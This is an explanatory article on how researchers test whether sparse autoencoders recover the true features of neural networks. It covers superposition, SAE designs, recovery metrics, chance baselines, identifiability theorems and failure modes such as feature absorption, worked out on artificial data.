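# Testing neural network feature extraction on systems with known structure

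## Why is it hard to tell whether feature extraction has worked?

Feature extraction is the attempt to recover the variables a trained neural network uses from the numbers inside it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A language model may have one variable for whether the current text is French and another for whether a bracket is still open. These variables arise during training, which adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are good. No programmer chose them, so researchers have to infer afterwards what they are.

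Since 2023 the main tool for feature extraction has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that breaks the internal states of the network being studied into parts. An SAE always produces parts, but it is hard to tell whether they are the variables the network uses, because nobody has the true list for a real language model. Researchers therefore also test SAEs and similar tools on systems they already know something about.

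### Features as directions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model, Pythia-70M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In that model, the list that runs from layer to layer, called the residual stream, has 512 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space.

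A single neuron occasionally represents one variable, but in language models a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activation space. In this view, the network represents that a text is French by adding some multiple of a fixed vector to the activation vector, and the fixed vector need not line up with any neuron.

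A feature is then a variable that the network represents internally, and most methods take it to be such a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, but advised against settling on one too early. A list of features is hard to check partly because there is no agreed account of what belongs on it.

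The claim that networks represent concepts as directions whose contributions add up is the linear representation hypothesis. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions d₁, d₂, … and are active with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is

x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. Whether a text is French is a complicated function of the text, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues argue that representing features as directions suits neural networks because a layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a direction in one step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they are the best description of some concepts. They find support for the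 weak version, list a number of counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

### Three features in two dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more than 512 features. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Suppose a two-dimensional space represents three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives a reading of how active that feature is. If only A is active, with strength 1, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. The two false readings are interference, which occurs because the directions are not perpendicular. A ReLU, the function that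 replaces negative numbers with zero, easily removes the interference here, leaving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

Now suppose A and B are both active with strength 1. The vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which show the right features at half their strength. If all three features are active with strength 1, their contributions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none are active.

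The arrangement therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs; at 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same kind of network, feature directions can stay perpendicular until the features represented outnumber the dimensions, at which point they must overlap. In high-dimensional spaces the overlap can be slight, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially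 with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. It would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise even when there are no more features than neurons.

A single activation vector doesn't determine which features produced it. In the example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so someone who saw only the activations could explain it equally well as A and B together or as a single feature D pointing in that direction. Choosing between these explanations requires many vectors and an assumption about what features are like.

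### The sparse autoencoder

The usual assumption is sparsity. Dictionary learning, a technique that researchers developed in the 1990s for images and other signals, looks for a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each data vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder does this with a network of one hidden layer. For an activation vector a it computes

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

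â = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E acts as a detector for one hidden unit, or latent. The vector b is a learned offset, c shifts the level at which each latent switches on, and f holds the latents' strengths, most of which are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction, and the reconstruction â is the sum of these directions, weighted by f, plus the offset b. This is the linear representation hypothesis written as a network. Superposition would require more latents than dimensions, so there are usually several times more.

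Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small. In the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, the loss is

‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αU

The first term, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, keeps the dictionary faithful to the data. The second penalizes active latents, and the number λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser description. Ideally, S would count the active latents, whose average number per input is called the L0. But a count does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no slope for gradient descent (training by small steps downhill) to follow. The original design instead uses the sum of the latents' strengths, the L1 norm. This pushes every strength towards zero, including those of latents that ought to be strongly active. Halving f and doubling the columns of D would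 also halve the penalty and change nothing else, so designers fix the columns at length 1. The last term, U, is optional and discourages dead latents, which never activate and so waste capacity.

Six variants recur in the literature:

- The standard L1 SAE is the one just described, with a ReLU and the L1 penalty.
- The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.
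- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and penalises the L0 itself by way of an approximate gradient.
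- The Matryoshka SAE of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) consists of nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input alone.
- The Matching Pursuit SAE of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects latents one at a time, and subtracts what each explains before selecting the next.

### Why a low loss proves little

The loss compares a with â and does not involve the true features, so a low loss is at most indirect evidence about them.

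An extreme case shows how indirect reconstruction and sparsity are as measures of feature extraction. Gao and colleagues imagine an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Its directions fill the space so densely that every activation vector has its own latent. Reconstruction is perfect and sparsity is as high as it can be, yet the dictionary contains no information about the network. Real SAEs are finite, but adding latents still makes a given reconstruction error easier to reach, whether or not those latents correspond to anything.

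The loss can even be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one. Suppose a network has a feature "animal" and a feature "dog", with perpendicular directions p and q, and that "dog" is never active without "animal". If both have strength 1, the true dictionary describes a text about a dog with two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2. A wrong dictionary could replace the "dog" latent with one that points along p + q. That latent describes the dog text by itself, for a penalty of about 1.41, and the "animal" latent is still used for cats and horses. Both dictionaries reconstruct the text's activations perfectly, but the wrong one is sparser, even though its "animal" latent does not activate on texts about dogs. This fault is called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measurements for SAEs, includes a test for it.

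The loss does have some support from theoretical and experimental work, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which training with an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. Such guarantees hold only under certain conditions. Barez and colleagues discuss these in terms of identifiability, which means that if some true dictionary produced the activations, training will recover it up to the order and scale of its entries. Classical results establish this when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, as A and B did with D, and Barez and colleagues expect strong overlap in large language models. SAEs of one design, trained on the same activations from different random starting points, can also end up with substantially different dictionaries, at most one of which can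 be the true one.

### Substitutes for the missing answer

When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced *SAEBench*, they conceded that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Researchers use proxy metrics, scores that stand in for feature recovery when the true features are unknown. Each metric measures something real, but researchers can determine how well it tracks recovery only by testing it on systems with known features.

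Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, or 1 − (mean squared error ÷ total variance). Like the loss, it can miss false latents, so the dictionary with the false "animal" latent scores 1, the maximum. It also treats all variation alike, whether or not it matters to the network's output. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, on a scale from 0 (the activations set to zero) to 1 (the model unchanged). Setting the activations to zero harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that scored 98.2 per cent on this measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much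 computation.

The auto-interpretability score tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. One language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and the score measures how accurate these predictions are. A description can score highly even if it is far too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every "stop" scores highly. Even a perfect description would tell us only which text activates the latent, not whether the network uses the latent's direction or which features the dictionary has missed.

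Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have already labelled, such as positive sentiment. The experimenter picks the one latent (or the few latents) whose activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on them alone. High accuracy means that the SAE has isolated the concept without having seen the labels. But the experimenter chooses which concepts to test. Gao and colleagues, who used 61 labelled datasets, acknowledge that their version relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE that found the network's real variables would score lower wherever those variables differ from our concepts, and most latents are never tested.

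Causal editing comes closest to testing whether a model uses the extracted features. In RAVEL, one of the tests that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, the experimenter copies the values of selected latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still name French as the language spoken there. This shows that the latents have a fairly specific effect, but not that they make up the whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few key latents may be enough to alter the output even when the concept is spread over many. Barez and colleagues likewise note that a direction that can switch a model's refusals on and off may be one of several structures the model uses to refuse.

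### Four kinds of test system

The alternative is to test feature extraction on a system other than a real language model, where the experimenter already knows part of the answer. Four kinds of system can be used, and they differ in what the experimenter knows.

Sampled data is generated without a neural network, so the experimenter knows exactly what went into it. A program fixes a set of directions, randomly chooses which features are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up according to the linear formula above. It records the directions, active features and strengths for every artificial activation vector, so one can compare an SAE's latents with the true features one by one. The program can also make features overlap, occur together, or depend on one another as "dog" does on "animal". But nothing guarantees that real activations have this form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso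 therefore present their sampled data as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work elsewhere.

Board-game networks are real trained networks with a well-documented subject. They learn to predict the next move from written records of games such as chess or Othello, without being shown a board. Because the rules determine the position after every move, a short program can label each activation vector with the contents of every square. Researchers therefore know the full state of the game, but they don't know the feature directions, or whether and how the network keeps track of the position. It might use one variable per square, or carry the same information in variables that no chess player would think of.

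In a constructed network, the experimenter knows the algorithm. They write a short procedure, such as one that checks whether brackets match, and either translate it directly into weights or train a network under constraints that make its internal states follow the procedure's steps. Unlike sampled data, this provides a known computation. The experimenter knows which intermediate variables exist, which part of the network carries each one, and how changing one should affect the output. This knowledge is exact when the weights are translated directly, but only as good as the constraints when the network is trained.

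A network with a language model's architecture but random weights has learned nothing, so none of its features can come from learning. It can therefore serve as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure of interest. If an SAE scores as well on this untrained network as on the trained one, the score is not evidence of learned features. However, the untrained network's activations still have some structure, because random weights preserve some of the structure of the input text.

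## How is recovery scored when the true features are known?

Recovery scores on sampled data compare a trained SAE's directions and activity with the true ones. The order of the latents is arbitrary, since shuffling them changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity, so the scores pair latents with features by similarity. Scale is also arbitrary, so the scores measure the angle between directions but not their lengths.

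Whether the sign is also arbitrary depends on the data. If strengths can be negative, flipping a direction and all its strengths makes no difference, so a latent that points exactly away from a feature is as good as one that points along it. But ReLU latents can't be negative, so in a standard SAE a latent that points exactly away from a feature is zero when only that feature is active. A score that ignores the sign still counts it as a perfect match.

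### Comparing directions

The basic quantity is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length 1. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If feature i has direction dᵢ and the latents have directions w₁, w₂, …, the best similarity for feature i is

bestᵢ = the largest wⱼ · dᵢ over all latents j

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compute this for every true feature and look for values above 0.8, the usual cut-off for recovery. This cut-off is loose, because a latent with a cosine of 0.8 is 37 degrees away from the feature and has 36 per cent of its squared length outside the feature's direction.

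Averaging the best similarities gives the mean max cosine similarity, which Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) use in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. An average over the true features falls when the SAE has missed some of them, but is unaffected by latents that match nothing. The reverse is true of an average over the latents. In either case, a single vector can be the best match for several others.

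The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) removes that freedom by allowing each latent and each feature only one partner. For L latents and N features, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it as

MCC = (1 ÷ min(L, N)) × the largest possible sum of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over one-to-one pairings

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without trying every possible pairing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report both the MCC and uniqueness. To compute uniqueness, they find the most similar feature for each latent, count the distinct features, and divide by L.

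A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and an SAE has learned latents at 0, 5 and 88 degrees. The absolute cosine similarities are:

| | Latent 1 (0°) | Latent 2 (5°) | Latent 3 (88°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (0°) | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.035 |
| Feature 2 (60°) | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.883 |
| Feature 3 (120°) | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.848 |

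The largest entries in the three rows are 1.000, 0.883 and 0.848, so the mean best similarity is 2.731 ÷ 3, or about 0.91. All three features are above the 0.8 cut-off, so recovery is complete by that measure. But features 2 and 3 have the same best match, latent 3, which lies between them, 28 degrees from one and 32 from the other.

Of the six possible pairings for the MCC, the best matches each latent with the feature of the same number, for a sum of 1.000 + 0.574 + 0.848 = 2.422 and an MCC of about 0.81. The second-best pairs latent 2 with feature 1, latent 3 with feature 2 and latent 1 with feature 3, for a sum of 0.996 + 0.883 + 0.500 = 2.379. The largest entries in the three columns belong to features 1, 1 and 2, which is two different features for three latents, so uniqueness is 2/3. Averaging these column maxima gives a mean max cosine similarity of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because none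 of them belong to feature 3.

The duplicate lowers the MCC but not the best similarities. However, the MCC is an average, so it doesn't show what went wrong. Three latents each 36 degrees from their features would also score 0.81. Uniqueness does reveal the duplicate, but it doesn't measure how good the matches are. Three poor latents score 1 as long as each is nearest to a different feature.

### Comparing activity

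A latent can have the right direction and still be active on the wrong inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matches best. The latent counts as active whenever its strength is above zero, and then

precision = inputs where both are active ÷ inputs where the latent is active

recall = inputs where both are active ÷ inputs where the feature is active

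F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy is misleading for features that are rarely active. The rarest features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark are active on about one input in 2,000, so a latent that never fired would be right 99.95 per cent of the time but have zero recall. F1 combines recall, which doesn't count false alarms, with precision, which doesn't count missed activations. It is high only if both are high, but a low F1 doesn't show which of them is low.

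Feature absorption shows why we need activity scores as well as direction scores. In the earlier example, the wrong dictionary had an "animal" latent and a second latent halfway between "animal" and "dog". Suppose that 40 per cent of the texts about animals are about dogs. The "animal" latent has a cosine similarity of 1 to the true "animal" direction, but it is inactive on dog texts, so its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. The second latent is active on exactly the dog texts, so its F1 for "dog" is 1, but its cosine similarity to "dog" is only 0.71, which is below the cut-off.

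That latent is as similar to "animal" as it is to "dog", and its F1 score depends on which feature we assign to it. It scores 1 as a detector of "dog" but only 0.57 as a detector of "animal", because its recall for "animal" is 0.4. This kind of F1 score therefore depends on the directions, since an error in them can change which feature the latent is supposed to detect.

The usual F1 score also averages over latents, each matched to the feature it fits best, whereas the MCC pairs latents and features one-to-one. In the example with three angles, latents 1 and 2 would both count as detectors of feature 1, and both could score highly. Feature 3 is no latent's best match, so the average would leave it out.

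None of these scores measures how strongly latents fire. An SAE whose latents all fired on the correct inputs and in the correct directions, but at half the correct strength, would score perfectly on all of them, though explained variance would reveal the error. Activity scores don't require the true directions, so researchers can adapt them to networks that play board games, where they are called coverage and board reconstruction.

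### What random directions score

If a dictionary has thousands of latents, some will resemble a given feature by chance. How closely they resemble it depends mainly on the number of dimensions.

Take a feature and a random direction, both of length 1, and rotate the space so that the feature lies along the first axis. Their cosine similarity is now simply the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D. A typical similarity is thus about 1/√D. In high dimensions the coordinate follows a bell curve of that width, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds x falls off roughly as e^(−Dx²/2). Among N random directions, about N × e^(−Dx²/2) will exceed x. The best of them should lie near the point where this number is 1, which gives

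x ≈ √(2 ln N ÷ D)

Korznikov and colleagues use 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and the same number of latents. The natural logarithm of 3,200 is 8.07, so the chance level is √(2 × 8.07 ÷ 100), or about 0.40. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, which gives a chance level of √(2 × 9.70 ÷ 768), or about 0.16.

The approximation is slightly too high, because the tails of the bell curve are thinner than e^(−Dx²/2). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give the exact distribution of the squared similarity, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. It yields about 0.36 for the 100-dimensional case and 0.149 for their own, consistent with the 0.15 they report as the average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour. Their appendix omits the factor of 2 from the approximation and gives it as √(ln N ÷ D), which would yield only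 0.11, but the reported 0.15 is correct.

The number of directions, N, matters little because the chance level depends on N only through its logarithm. In 768 dimensions, a thousand times as many directions would raise the approximate chance level only from 0.16 to 0.21, whereas cutting the dimensions to a quarter would double it. A mean best similarity of 0.4 is therefore close to chance in 100 dimensions and well above it in 768, so raw averages from different test systems are not comparable. The 0.8 cut-off is safer because a random direction in 100 dimensions practically never reaches it, although in two dimensions, ignoring sign, one does so 41 per cent of the time.

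Uniqueness also has a high chance level. If each of 4,096 random latents is nearest to a randomly chosen feature out of 16,384, there are few collisions, and uniqueness is about 0.88. High uniqueness is evidence of recovery only if the similarities are also high.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A low score counts against an SAE only if the true dictionary is identifiable, so that no other explains the data equally well.

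A classical identifiability theorem comes from Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*. They consider the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest total L1 norm, among dictionaries whose directions have length 1. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are exactly as many directions as dimensions, K of each, and together they span the space.
- Each feature is active independently with the same probability p, which is below 4/5, and active features have normally distributed strengths of either sign.
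- The number of samples, M, is greater than πK ÷ 2(1 − p)².
- No direction overlaps too much with the others. For each direction, take its dot products with all the others, square them, add them up and take the square root. The largest result must be less than 1 − p − √(πK ÷ 2M).

The probability that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 criterion then rapidly approaches one once the number of samples exceeds a constant times K log K. At a local minimum, no small change to the dictionary lowers the L1 criterion.

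The overlap condition allows directions to be closer together when features are sparser. With two directions and plenty of samples, it requires their cosine similarity to be below 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the time each feature is active. If p is 10 per cent, the directions may be as close as 26 degrees, but if p is half, they must be more than 60 degrees apart. With many directions, the condition limits the square root of the sum of each direction's squared dot products with the others. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's squared dot products with 767 others average 1/768 each, so the square root of their sum is about 1, which exceeds the limit for every p. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a random set of 768 directions. Such a set may still be identifiable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning*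 (2015) later gave a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary in the same setting.

The theorem has two larger gaps. It excludes superposition because it allows no more features than dimensions, and Gribonval and Schnass left the overcomplete case open. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the true dictionary, since the criterion may have other local minima where training can get stuck. In two-dimensional simulations, Gribonval and Schnass typically found no other local minima.

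Hillar and Sommer do allow superposition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). They assume that each sample contains at most k active features and that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector. The second assumption is called the spark condition. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the introductory example satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because A and B together give the same vector as C with strength −1. If the condition holds and the samples are sufficiently varied, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces each sample exactly with at most k active entries must be the true one, up to order and scale.

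When each sample contains one feature (k = 1), the samples lie on lines through the origin, and each line is a feature. When each sample contains two (k = 2), samples with features A and B fill one plane, samples with A and C fill another, and the line where the planes meet is A. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer compare the subspaces that different sets of features span.

The theorem's guarantee requires samples from every possible set of k features. For 16 features with 3 active, there are 560 such sets, and if the strengths are random, 4 samples from each are enough, or 2,240 in all. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the same rule requires more than 10⁵⁰ samples. The paper acknowledges that its numbers could be improved, so fewer may well suffice, but the theorem can't guarantee recovery at that scale.

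Song and colleagues apply the result to the TopK SAE, which has at most k active latents. Two TopK SAEs trained on sufficiently varied data must have the same dictionary if each reconstructs the data perfectly and if encoding any k-sparse combination of its own directions returns that same combination. The researchers tested this on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, using SAEs with 16 latents. The TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97 and the standard L1 SAE 0.63. In so few dimensions, the best similarity between a feature and 16 random directions averages about 0.68 before the one-to-one rule lowers it, so 0.63 is hardly evidence of recovery. The TopK result is convincing, but SAEs trained on language models never reconstruct perfectly, so they meet the theorem's conditions only approximately.

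Other recent theorems rest on different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where features are so rare that almost every input has at most one, provided there are at least as many latents as features and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers superposition with an unknown number of features and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. It also assumes a limit on how many features each input contains.

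Finding the right directions doesn't always determine which latents should be active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) construct a dictionary for which any sufficiently sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Ruling this out requires a dictionary that roughly preserves lengths, so that the size of a reconstruction matches the size of the latent activations that produce it. They prove that the activations are then nearly determined, provided that this holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data and that those combinations are varied enough. A high MCC with a low F1 can therefore occur either because the encoder fails to find the right latents or because the directions don't determine which latents are right.

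Nelson and colleagues use "identifiable" in a weaker sense than the classical theorems. They require only that repeated training gives nearly the same dictionary and activity, which researchers can check without knowing the true features. Reliable recovery requires this repeatability, but repeatability isn't enough to establish it, because every run could make the same mistake.

### When the numbers of latents and features differ

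Most of these guarantees assume at least one latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer, so they recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features. Having fewer latents than features changes the meaning of the scores and the solutions that training favors.

The MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of true features, whichever is smaller. An SAE with 4,096 latents that learned 4,096 features exactly and missed the other 12,288 would have an MCC of 1 and a uniqueness of 1, and could have a mean F1 of 1. But the share of features above the 0.8 cut-off would be 25 per cent, and the mean best similarity over all the true features would be about 0.35, since the missed ones would score about 0.14 by chance. A paper that reports an MCC should therefore also give the numbers of latents and true features.

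Chance also inflates the score of a small dictionary, because each latent has many features it could resemble. Song and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.74 with 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions. Most of that score is due to chance, since random latents would reach about 0.67 in the same setting.

Training can also steer a small dictionary away from the exact feature directions. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular, both have strength 1 when active, and the SAE has a single latent and no offset. Of every three inputs, two contain A alone and one contains both A and B. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first two perfectly but misses B in the third, for a total squared error of 1. If the latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards B, the error is 0.15 on each input with A alone and 0.29 on the input with both, or 0.59 in total. The tilted latent therefore has a lower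 loss, though its cosine similarity to A is only 0.92. With a second latent, the SAE could represent A and B exactly, and the error would be zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing "hedging" and regard it as a fault that better designs should overcome even when latents are scarce.

In a small dictionary, more latents also match common features than rare ones. In the same 20-dimensional setting, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups with different frequencies. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common had about 2.6 times as many. A score that counts every feature equally will therefore be lower than one that weights features by how often they occur.

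When an SAE has more latents than there are features, MCC leaves out the extra latents. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on 80 features and obtained an MCC of 0.95, which excludes the 80 unmatched latents. When they used the same formula to compare two of the trained dictionaries with each other, the score was only 0.77. The SAEs had learned several good versions of some features, and different runs produced different versions. Uniqueness can't exceed 0.5 here, however good the latents are, because there are only 80 features for 160 latents to match.

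## What have small artificial datasets taught about how sparse autoencoders fail?

When an artificial dataset has only a handful of features, researchers can work out by hand what an SAE should learn and compare that with what it learns in training. On the first of these datasets, SAEs recovered nearly all the features. Later datasets, each built around a single complication, revealed three faults: absorption, hedging, and mixing caused by too low an L0. In all three, a wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the true one, so more data or longer training does not fix them.

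### The basic recipe

As outlined in the introduction, a program fixes the feature directions, then creates each data point by choosing which features are active and how strongly, and adding up their directions scaled by strength. The directions are usually random, but if there are no more features than dimensions, the program can make them perpendicular, which rules out interference. In the simplest case, it activates each feature independently with a set probability and gives every active feature a strength of 1.

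Most complications come from choosing which features are active. To make features occur together, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a normally distributed number for each feature and activate the feature when its number exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.64, for example, activates a feature on 5 per cent of inputs. If the numbers for two features are positively correlated, the features occur together more often than chance, or less often if the correlation is negative. The correlation doesn't change how often each feature occurs. To make a child feature depend on a parent, they set the child to zero whenever the parent is inactive. This makes the child rarer, so they have to start it at a higher frequency to compensate.

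### The first recovery tests

*Toy Models of Superposition* used only part of this method. Elhage and colleagues chose how often each of five features was active, but the network learned the features' directions in a two-dimensional space. The experiment did not settle whether anyone could recover the features from the activations alone.

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could recover known features. The team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, drew random directions for twice as many features as dimensions, made some features much more common than others, and correlated their activity. Marks and colleagues later followed this approach with 512 features in 256 dimensions, 36 of them active at a time. The Conjecture team trained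 standard L1 SAEs and scored them by mean max cosine similarity over the true features. The SAEs recovered the features almost completely, which slightly surprised the team because they had thought it plausible that an SAE would find another dictionary that reconstructed the data just as well.

With as many latents as features, the sparsity penalty had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3 for the SAE to recover the features. With a weaker penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss the features, so reconstruction error could not be used to choose the penalty. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered nearly all the features, although the larger ones needed a stronger penalty.

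Both settings were easy to choose with the true features at hand. For real networks, Conjecture proposed three substitutes:

- Dead latents almost never appeared while there were no more latents than features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, so one could look for the largest dictionary and strongest penalty that left none dead.
- As the penalty increased, both parts of the loss stayed nearly flat over a certain range, and recovery was high where the two flat ranges coincided.
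- Two dictionaries of different sizes should agree closely only if both have found the true features, since there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right.

Marks and colleagues found partial support for the last idea. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs, and the better a latent matched its counterpart in the other SAE, the better it tended to match a true feature (correlation 0.625). But each SAE also had a cluster of seldom-active latents, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that closely matched latents in the other SAE and resembled no true feature.

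In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledged that the Conjecture team's results on a small language model looked substantially different from those on artificial data. One possible reason is that real features depend on one another in ways the artificial ones did not. Later researchers therefore added one kind of dependence at a time to artificial data, mostly using perpendicular feature directions to rule out superposition as the cause of any failures.

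### Absorption

The earlier example of "animal" and "dog" showed that a wrong dictionary can be sparser than the true one when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault absorption and traced how training produces it.

Suppose a parent feature is active on 20 per cent of inputs and its child on 5 per cent, always together with the parent. Their directions, p and q, are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. The wrong dictionary has a latent for "parent without child", with direction p, and a latent for "parent plus child", with direction p + q. The table gives the number of active latents.

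| Input | Share of inputs | True dictionary | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the wrong one has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The parent is active on 20 per cent of inputs, but the wrong dictionary's parent latent fires on only 15 per cent, for a recall of 0.75. Its other latent fires exactly when the child is active, but has absorbed the parent's direction, so its cosine similarity to the child's direction is only 0.71.

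An SAE's encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent latent reads the direction p − q, its reading is 1 for the parent alone and 1 − 1 = 0 for the parent and child together. Chanin and colleagues also consider everything in between, with a parent latent that reads p − δq and a child latent that writes q + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. On inputs with both features, the latents' strengths are 1 − δ and 1, so the average L1 penalty is

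0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.25 − 0.05δ

Every small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so gradient descent can move all the way from the true dictionary to the wrong one. The number of active latents, by contrast, stays at 0.25 until δ reaches 1. The proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as in most SAEs, the latent has to fire more strongly to compensate. The L1 penalty then falls only to about 0.22, but it still falls at every step.

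The experiment used an L1 SAE with four latents and data built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature's direction into the rarer one's latent, as in the calculation above. The other two features remained intact.

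Absorption was only partial when the data were less regular. When the parent feature's strength varied, a single latent could no longer represent both features at every strength, so the parent latent supplied a small correction. It fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on an input where both features had strength 1. When the parent was absent from 5 per cent of the child's occurrences, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both, so some absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy.

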